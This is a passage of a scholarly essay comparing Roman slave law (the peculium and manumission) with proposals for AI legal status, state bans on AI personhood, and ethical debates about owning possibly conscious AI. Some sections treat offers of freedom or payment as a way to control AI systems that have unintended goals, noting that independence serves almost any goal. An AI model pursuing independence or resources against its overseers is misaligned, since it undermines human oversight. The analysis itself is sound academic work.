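| Can anyone revoke it? | Rarely, mainly for serious ingratitude | Yes, the holding company can suspend or dissolve the arrangement | Yes, the bundle is adjustable |

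Leibo and colleagues' proposal borrows the peculium from Roman law. Brensing's proposal builds on modern company law and mentions Roman slavery only as an example of law wrongly treating agents as objects.

The two-company plan is closer to the peculium than to manumission, since the AI remains property. A human-controlled owner entrusts assets to the AI, which can trade with them but owns nothing, and creditors seek payment from those assets first.

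Brensing describes the holding company as ultimately liable, but a parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's debts. Brensing relies partly on the power of courts to disregard the separation between companies when someone uses it to evade legal obligations. An ordinary supplier whose customer has simply run out of money could find it difficult to prove such evasion. A written guarantee from the holding company would protect the supplier better.

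In a passage that Brensing quotes, Hadfield and Koh (2025) come nearer to making the AI itself a person. They suggest that AI agents could be sued in their own names, provided they also had assets in their own names that a court could seize. This answers Chopra and White's question about where the money for a judgment would come from. But the law would have to recognise the assets as the agent's property, because an owner who could withdraw them at will could leave the court nothing to seize.

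These proposals also differ from manumission in whether the status can be revoked. An irrevocable status lets outsiders make long contracts with confidence, but leaves no remedy if the grant was a mistake. Brensing's plan automatically suspends the AI's independence after a serious breach, such as breaking criminal law. It also provides for a review if the company cannot earn enough to continue. If the company dissolves, the plan distributes the remaining assets according to its stated purposes. Creditors would need to be paid first, or people would hesitate to trade with a business that its owner could close at any time.

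### Freedom as an incentive

A Roman master could offer freedom as a reward because slaves already wanted it. An AI developer has more control over what its system pursues. If the developer can train the system to keep honest accounts, a promise of freedom adds little. If that training fails, the developer has no good reason to assume that the system wants freedom or would behave well after getting it.

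A promise of freedom might still influence a system that had acquired goals its developer never intended, since independence would help it pursue almost any goal. But keeping the promise would mean freeing the systems whose goals people understood least. Once free, the system would also lose this reason to behave well. Roman law reduced this problem by leaving patrons with claims on the slaves they had freed, and a legal status that could be revoked would reduce it more directly.

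Chopra and White imagined agents that would change their behaviour and even their goals in response to a threat of punishment. Such an agent could presumably respond to rewards too, but it would need grounds for trusting a promised reward. Under Roman law, an heir who had accepted an estate could not cancel the freedom that the will had promised to a statuliber. An AI system without legal standing could not enforce a similar promise, so a trustee or regulator would have to do so on its behalf.

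The operator might also replace the system before it received the reward. A slave who saved for ten years was still the same person at the end, but an operator may retire an AI model after a year and give its job to a successor. Freeing the successor would not reward the model that did the work.

Brensing's plan contains a weaker incentive. The operating company keeps half its net profits to stay stable and expand its capabilities. The other half goes to research, legal initiatives and political campaigning, including for the possible recognition of artificial entities. An AI running the company could therefore help pay for a campaign to change its own status. But it could pay for years without any change in that status, whereas a slave whose master's will set a price of ten gold coins knew exactly what he had to pay.

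### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. An Idaho law that took effect on July 1, 2022 provides that artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". Utah followed on May 1, 2024. Section 63G-32-102 of the Utah Code, *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. Liebman notes that this covers courts, local governments and the legislature itself.

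AI was not the main concern in Idaho or Utah. Idaho's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, told a committee that the agriculture industry had raised the issue because it feared legal personhood for animals. She also described a planned Texas brothel whose robots were supposedly about to receive workers' rights. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals", which would have included human beings, so she added "nonhuman". She also added a clause protecting companies. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, challenged Utah's law in January 2025. A trial court dismissed the case that May because it considered the dispute unsuitable for courts to decide.

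Counts of such laws vary. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have introduced or enacted them, and lists North Dakota among those that enacted one. But North Dakota's legislature removed the prohibition before passing its bill in 2023, leaving a general definition of "person".

Tennessee is probably the third state to bar legal personhood for AI. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reports that the legislature had passed Senate Bill 837 by April 20, and AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* reports that Governor Bill Lee signed it. However, The Regulatory Review still listed the bill as pending in June.

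Oklahoma's House passed a bill barring legal personhood for AI by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. A Senate committee approved it, but it seems to have gone no further. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (June 2026) described a law on AI in schools as one of the state's few AI regulations and reported that Maynard, a legislator behind several AI bills, hoped to bring some of the ideas back. The Regulatory Review also listed bills in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri.

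These bars on legal personhood would affect the Roman devices differently. Utah's law should not prohibit a fund that caps an owner's liability, because such a fund does not make the AI a person. Pagallo's other version of the digital peculium, in which only the robot is liable, would probably be unlawful there, because the Utah Code defines legal personhood to include a person's obligations as well as rights. Someone in Utah could sign a deed freeing a chimpanzee or an AI system, but no court in the state could recognise either as a legal person.

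A company run by an AI is harder to classify. Utah's law denies personhood to the AI, but the company is a legal person in its own right. Idaho's law, which Liebman reproduces in full, protects companies and other business entities that the state recognised before July 1, 2022. If that date refers to types of business, a new AI-run company could qualify as an ordinary company. If it refers to individual businesses, the clause would not protect any company formed since then, including those run entirely by people.

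## Ethical objections to the slavery analogy and the replies

Roman slaves were human beings whose owners treated them as equipment. A lawyer who compares them with software can seem to treat them the same way, and several writers on AI object to the analogy for that reason. Their objections apply more to manumission than to the peculium. A digital peculium is a way of paying creditors, and it does not depend on what the agent is. Manumission turns property into a person, so anyone who applies it to an AI system has to explain why the system should become a person.

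### Comparing people with tools

Heine and Quintavalla concede in their introduction that slaves could think and feel, which they say AI systems cannot, and that slaves did far more than an AI system could do on its own. They therefore refuse to treat Roman law as a blueprint for AI or an argument for making robots legal persons. They borrow only the structure of delegation, in which the law divides risk between an owner and outsiders.

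This answer works well for the peculium. A Roman father could also give one to a son in his legal power, and creditors could sue the father on it, so the device never depended on slavery.

Their premise about what AI can do is now out of date, however. In January 2023 they could write that most AI systems had a human in the loop, but AI agents now carry out long tasks with little supervision. This makes the delegation problem more like the Roman one. It also means that the moral difference between a slave and an AI system depends mainly on the claim that AI systems feel nothing, which is much harder to check than which tasks they can do.

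In a footnote, Deibel defends studying slave law. She writes that slavery is immoral, both in history and for the millions of people who live in it today, but that examining its legal rules does not mean adopting "a slavery narrative" for modern law. Her account of Rome also strengthens the ethical objection to the analogy. The Romans, including the jurists who developed the rules on the peculium, never doubted that slaves were human, and they justified slavery by the practical needs of farming and trade.

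Manumission is harder to defend as a borrowed structure because it changed the slave's legal status. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) calls the analogy between emancipation and the recognition of machines "powerful but perilous". The analogy can trivialise the achievement of human rights and hide the difference between feeling something and simulating it. He borrows the term "android fallacy" from Neil Richards and William Smart for the mistake of attributing moral agency to a machine because it behaves sociably.

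The word "slave" is itself a problem, because most English-speaking readers will think of the Atlantic slave trade before they think of Rome. The robot servant has also carried associations with slavery since Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which took the word "robot" from a Czech word for forced labour. In *Race After Technology* (2019), the sociologist Ruha Benjamin discusses a 1957 magazine article that promised American readers robot slaves by 1965. The article's line "We'll all have personal slaves again" makes sense only to readers who picture themselves among the owners.

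The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in *Robots should be slaves* (2010) that people fully own robots and determine their goals, so nobody should describe robots as persons or hold them responsible for what they do. She wrote that treating robots as human further dehumanises real people and leads to bad decisions about resources and responsibility. In *Clones should not be slaves* (2015), she explains that she had expected the word "slave" to stress that robots were not human, because she took it for granted that everyone agreed humans could not be slaves. She learned from the reception of her work that nobody can use the word without invoking its human history, and she dropped the line from her talks.

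Her argument still holds after the change of wording, as does most of the case for a digital peculium. In a chapter abstract posted on barnoldlaw (2023), the philosopher David Gunkel calls the serious proposals for treating robots as slaves "Slavery 2.0" and criticises them all. His criticism applies less strongly to a proposal for a segregated fund than to one that would put the robot itself in a slave's position, between person and thing.

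### Earning a freedom already due

If an AI system has feelings or other interests that matter morally, comparing it with a slave is less of an insult to slaves, but manumission is a worse model. If the system has a moral claim to freedom, it has that claim before its owner frees it. An owner who first makes it pay, or render accounts for ten years, repeats what Roman owners did to people.

Proposals to manumit AI therefore face a dilemma. If an AI system has no interests, manumission frees nobody and invokes the suffering of real slaves for no purpose. If it does have interests, its owner should not be the one to set the terms of its release.

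One possible reply is that makers are entitled to own even an AI that has interests. *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), by the legal theorist Lawrence Solum, considers this claim. Its best support is John Locke's theory that people own what they make by their labour, since an AI system is a product of labour. Solum responds that parents produce and raise children without owning them. Locke's theory also starts from the idea that each person owns himself or herself, so applying it to an AI requires first deciding whether the AI is a thing that can be owned.

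*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes fictional persons, such as companies, from non-fictional persons, such as human beings. The law creates companies and can give them whatever rights are useful, or dissolve them, but it only recognises human beings, who exist anyway and whose basic rights it cannot take back. This distinction helps to show what is wrong with manumission as a model for AI, because manumission left the decision to the owner. That might be tolerable for a status that the law invents for convenience, but it lets the one party who profits from withholding recognition decide whether a non-fictional person receives it.

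Bryson would avoid the dilemma by never building such a system. She agrees that nobody should own a "moral subject", a being to which we owe something for its own sake. But companies will own whatever they manufacture, so she concludes that they must not manufacture moral subjects. In her view, intelligence alone does not make something a moral subject, so companies can still build plenty of useful machines. She treats the artificial people of *R.U.R.* and *Blade Runner* as modified clones, and thinks owning them would be wrong and would damage them permanently.

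This is consistent, and it would prevent the problem if every developer followed it. But it requires developers to know which traits make something a moral subject and whether a given system has them. It also doesn't address what to do with a system already built by mistake.

Pagallo offers a more modest protection, arguing in answer to the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt that the law can punish the abuse of robots without making them persons. Alexander and colleagues support this argument by pointing out that statutes protect the welfare of animals while classifying them as objects. Chesterman suggests that laws against wantonly destroying social robots could work in a similar way, although he thinks they would protect human sensibilities more than the robots. Pagallo's answer is enough to deal with cruelty but not ownership, because a law against beating a dog still lets its owner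 sell it.

### When nobody knows

The dilemma assumes that we know whether the system has interests, but we may well not. In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) compares five policies for treating an AI system that might or might not be a person. His example is a system called Billy, which has a 15 per cent chance of deserving the full moral rights of a human being.

| Policy | What it would mean | Cost to the system if it is a person | Cost to humans if it is not |
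|---|---|---|---|
| No rights | Owners use, alter or delete it as they like | The equivalent of slavery and murder | None |
| Full rights | It can vote, own property, reproduce and keep its privacy | None | Humans give up money, political power and even lives for artefacts |
| Animal-like rights | Owners may not abuse it, and need a good reason to delete it | Still the equivalent of slavery and murder | Small |
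| Credence-weighted rights | It gets 15 per cent of a vote, and so on | Serious oppression | Lower, though large numbers could still swing elections |
| Patchy rights | It gets full rights in some areas and none in others | Second-class citizenship | Serious, because humans could interfere less |

Credence-weighting produces odd results, even though it looks fair. A rescuer choosing between one human and a group of Billies would save the human if there were six Billies, but the Billies if there were seven. If the penalty for defrauding a human of $1,000 were $3,000, the penalty for defrauding Billy of the same amount would be $450, leaving the fraudster with a $550 profit.

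Schwitzgebel thinks patchy rights might be the best of the five. He would sooner withhold votes and reproduction than free speech or protection from assault, because an AI system that could easily copy itself and vote might transform politics. Property is a harder case, because a system that owned nothing would depend on other people's goodwill, which in practice might amount to slavery, while one with unlimited property could become very powerful. He suggests capping property at a generous middle-class level. A peculium would not end the system's dependence, because the master could take it away.

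All five policies have a serious drawback. Schwitzgebel's first advice, like Bryson's, is not to create such systems, but his reason is different. Bryson wants developers to leave out the traits of a moral subject, while Schwitzgebel wants them to avoid doubtful cases too.

Uncertainty about whether an AI system has interests justifies some delay in freeing it while somebody gathers evidence. It doesn't justify making freedom depend on payment, because a system's earnings show only that it is good at earning. The usual Roman conditions, paying a price or submitting accounts, tested the slave's usefulness to the owner. Safety could justify restrictions even on a system that is a person, much as it justifies quarantine, but release from quarantine doesn't depend on payment either. A process consistent with these objections would be a public assessment followed by recognition, which has very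 little in common with Roman manumission.

### The case for keeping conscious AI as property

*Ethically Enslaving AI* (2025) defends the position that most of these writers try to avoid. The preprint argues on political grounds that people will be slow to accept conscious machines as equals, partly from prejudice in favour of their own kind and partly from fear of losing control. On this argument, property status with welfare protections might win acceptance sooner than civil rights, and the ugliness of the word "slave" would create pressure for improvement.

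The scheme scores each system on consciousness, self-awareness and agency, and places it in one of five tiers according to its lowest score. Tier 3 systems, which can suffer, receive protections like those in animal welfare law. Tier 4, called "Slaves", is for conscious systems that can act independently. They remain property, but nobody may deactivate or destroy them, and the state could own them or appoint a guardian. The preprint describes this tier as "a bridge, not a destination". Tier 5 systems, called "Second-Class Citizens", are free and can own property and make contracts, but cannot vote or create artificial offspring without government permission.

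The preprint's tier system improves on manumission in that a system meeting the criteria for a tier must move into it, whether or not its owner consents. The preprint also calls for public test results and third-party oversight, which would make it harder for an owner to hold a system back.

The lowest-score rule is a weakness. A system with a great capacity for suffering but little ability to act alone would stay in a low tier because of its poor agency score. It would then miss protections that its consciousness warrants, even though dependence does not make suffering less important.

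The larger difficulty is the reason *Ethically Enslaving AI* gives for Tier 4. The paper accepts that one could argue for giving these systems the rights humans have, but keeps them as property because granting those rights would cause social upheaval. Upheaval is a real harm, and a gradual transition might do better than a reform that provokes a backlash. But the burden of waiting for other people's attitudes to change would fall on the systems, and the scheme sets no deadline for ending the wait.

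### The legal ban on slavery

The law of slavery today consists mostly of prohibitions. The Slavery Convention of 1926 defines slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises the powers of ownership, so the definition covers only persons. American courts have read the Thirteenth Amendment in a similar way. In *Tilikum v. Sea World* (2012), a federal court in California dismissed a claim that a marine park held five orcas in slavery, because the amendment protects only persons, and orcas are not persons.

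As long as the law classifies AI systems as objects, owning one cannot legally be slavery. Alexander and colleagues think this is workable for the systems of 2025, but expect problems if later ones closely resemble humans. Only the classification would then separate ordinary ownership from slavery, which the law prohibits absolutely. One country might recognise such a system as a person while another allowed it to be bought and sold.

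Alexander and colleagues support the warning with American history. Lawmakers had to decide whether to count slaves as part of a state's population, and courts had to decide what happened when an owner took a slave into a free state. In *Dred Scott* (1857), the Supreme Court ruled against a man who claimed his freedom because he had lived on free soil, and denied that freed slaves could be citizens, although some had been voting for years. Alexander and colleagues argue that such confusion contributed to the Civil War, and that categories that are part person and part object are untenable.

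The American conflict between jurisdictions is a good precedent for their concern, and state laws against AI personhood make a similar conflict easy to imagine. They also suggest that the strain of treating slaves as both persons and things led to Roman reforms that may have helped end slavery. Rome is a poor precedent, though, because the praetors relieved much of that strain by allowing new lawsuits against masters, and Justinian's Digest was still regulating slaves in detail in 533. A legal system can apparently keep an incoherent category for centuries if powerful people find it useful. The case against a halfway status for conscious AI is therefore stronger as a moral argument than as a prediction that the law would break down.

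Alexander and colleagues favour recognising a limited class of future systems as non-fictional persons, with protection from slavery among their basic rights. They argue that the public would still have protection, because courts already balance one person's rights against another's and switching an AI system off for a time need not harm it permanently. They also reject starting with a company-like status and upgrading it later, since a company cannot turn into a human-like person. If they are right, an AI system could not move step by step from the peculium to freedom. The law would have to recognise it as a person in a separate decision, and the ban on slavery would apply from then on.

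### Slave law as an authority

Chesterman objects to the peculium on more practical grounds. He finds it interesting as an example of creative legal thinking, but notes that Pagallo himself called it a sort of "proto-limited liability company". Legislatures can already create structures of that kind, and he writes that relying on long-discarded slave law "is not the strongest case to be made" for doing so.

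Modern law also addresses many of the same problems. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute for American states, validates contracts made through software without treating the software as a person. If AI systems need something more, Chesterman would allow them company structures, provided that any limit on liability is transparent and subject to the usual rules. For the near term he prefers traceable code, strict duties of oversight and compulsory financial security. He opposes making the AI itself liable, because a manufacturer could then leave an injured pedestrian to claim against a machine with no assets.

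He is right about how to argue for a reform. A legislator who wants a protected fund for AI agents would be wise to propose one without mentioning Rome. But scholars can use Roman law as evidence without treating it as an authority. The jurists spent centuries working out what happens when an owner empties a fund, lends to it, or lets one agent employ another. A modern drafter can learn from their answers which loopholes to expect, and Heine and Quintavalla's phrase "stock of knowledge" means no more than this. Company law is open to moral objection too, since, as Chesterman observes, a form invented to limit risk "now shelters power".

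Company law can't replace manumission as an analogy, because a company is a legal person from the day it exists. The closest modern parallel is a child's passage to adulthood. In Chopra and White's terms, the child moves from dependent to independent legal personhood. This happens at an age when the law presumes maturity, without the child paying anyone. It is a far better moral model than a slave's purchase of freedom, but it doesn't show how property could become a person, because a child is a legal person from birth.

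### Freedom as a means of control

Historians have found that manumission was often part of how slavery worked, though modern readers tend to see it as slavery's opposite. In *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), the sociologist Orlando Patterson compared sixty-six slaveholding societies and described slavery as a single process that brought people in, kept them on the margin of society, and ended in manumission or death. Keith Hopkins argued in *Conquerors and Slaves* (1978) that frequent manumission strengthened Roman slavery, because the hope of freedom kept slaves working hard and the price they paid for it let owners buy younger replacements.

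The Roman rules fit this account. A promise of freedom in a will could keep a slave obedient until the owner died, and patrons often kept claims on the people they had freed. Neither practice weakened slavery for those who remained in it.

Manumission was more than a trick. Freedom was an enormous gain for the person who got it, and some of the rules worked against owners, such as the one that freed a statuliber when the heir refused the money. Freeing slaves may also have had effects that no owner intended. In *The Unfree*, his review in Commentary, Robert Nisbet singles out Patterson's contention that freeing a slave dramatised the difference between the free and the unfree, and so helped people to form the idea of freedom at all.

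The history of Roman manumission matters most to anyone who would offer AI systems freedom as a reward for good behaviour. Supporters could defend the offer as a way to control a powerful new technology. If the system has no interests, that defence is fair, and the offer is an engineering method that may or may not work. But if the system does have interests, the offer gives its owner a reason to keep freedom scarce, as manumission did in Rome.

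An owner can offer an incentive other than freedom. Alexander and colleagues describe a pilot in which Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish offered Anthropic's model Claude money to cooperate with safety work, then donated it to a charity of the model's "choosing". Alexander and colleagues suggest that the arrangement would be more stable if Claude could hold assets in its own name. Such a payment resembles wages, which people earn without having to buy their freedom first. But paying a worker does not settle whether anyone may own them, and a Roman slave with a large peculium could still be sold.
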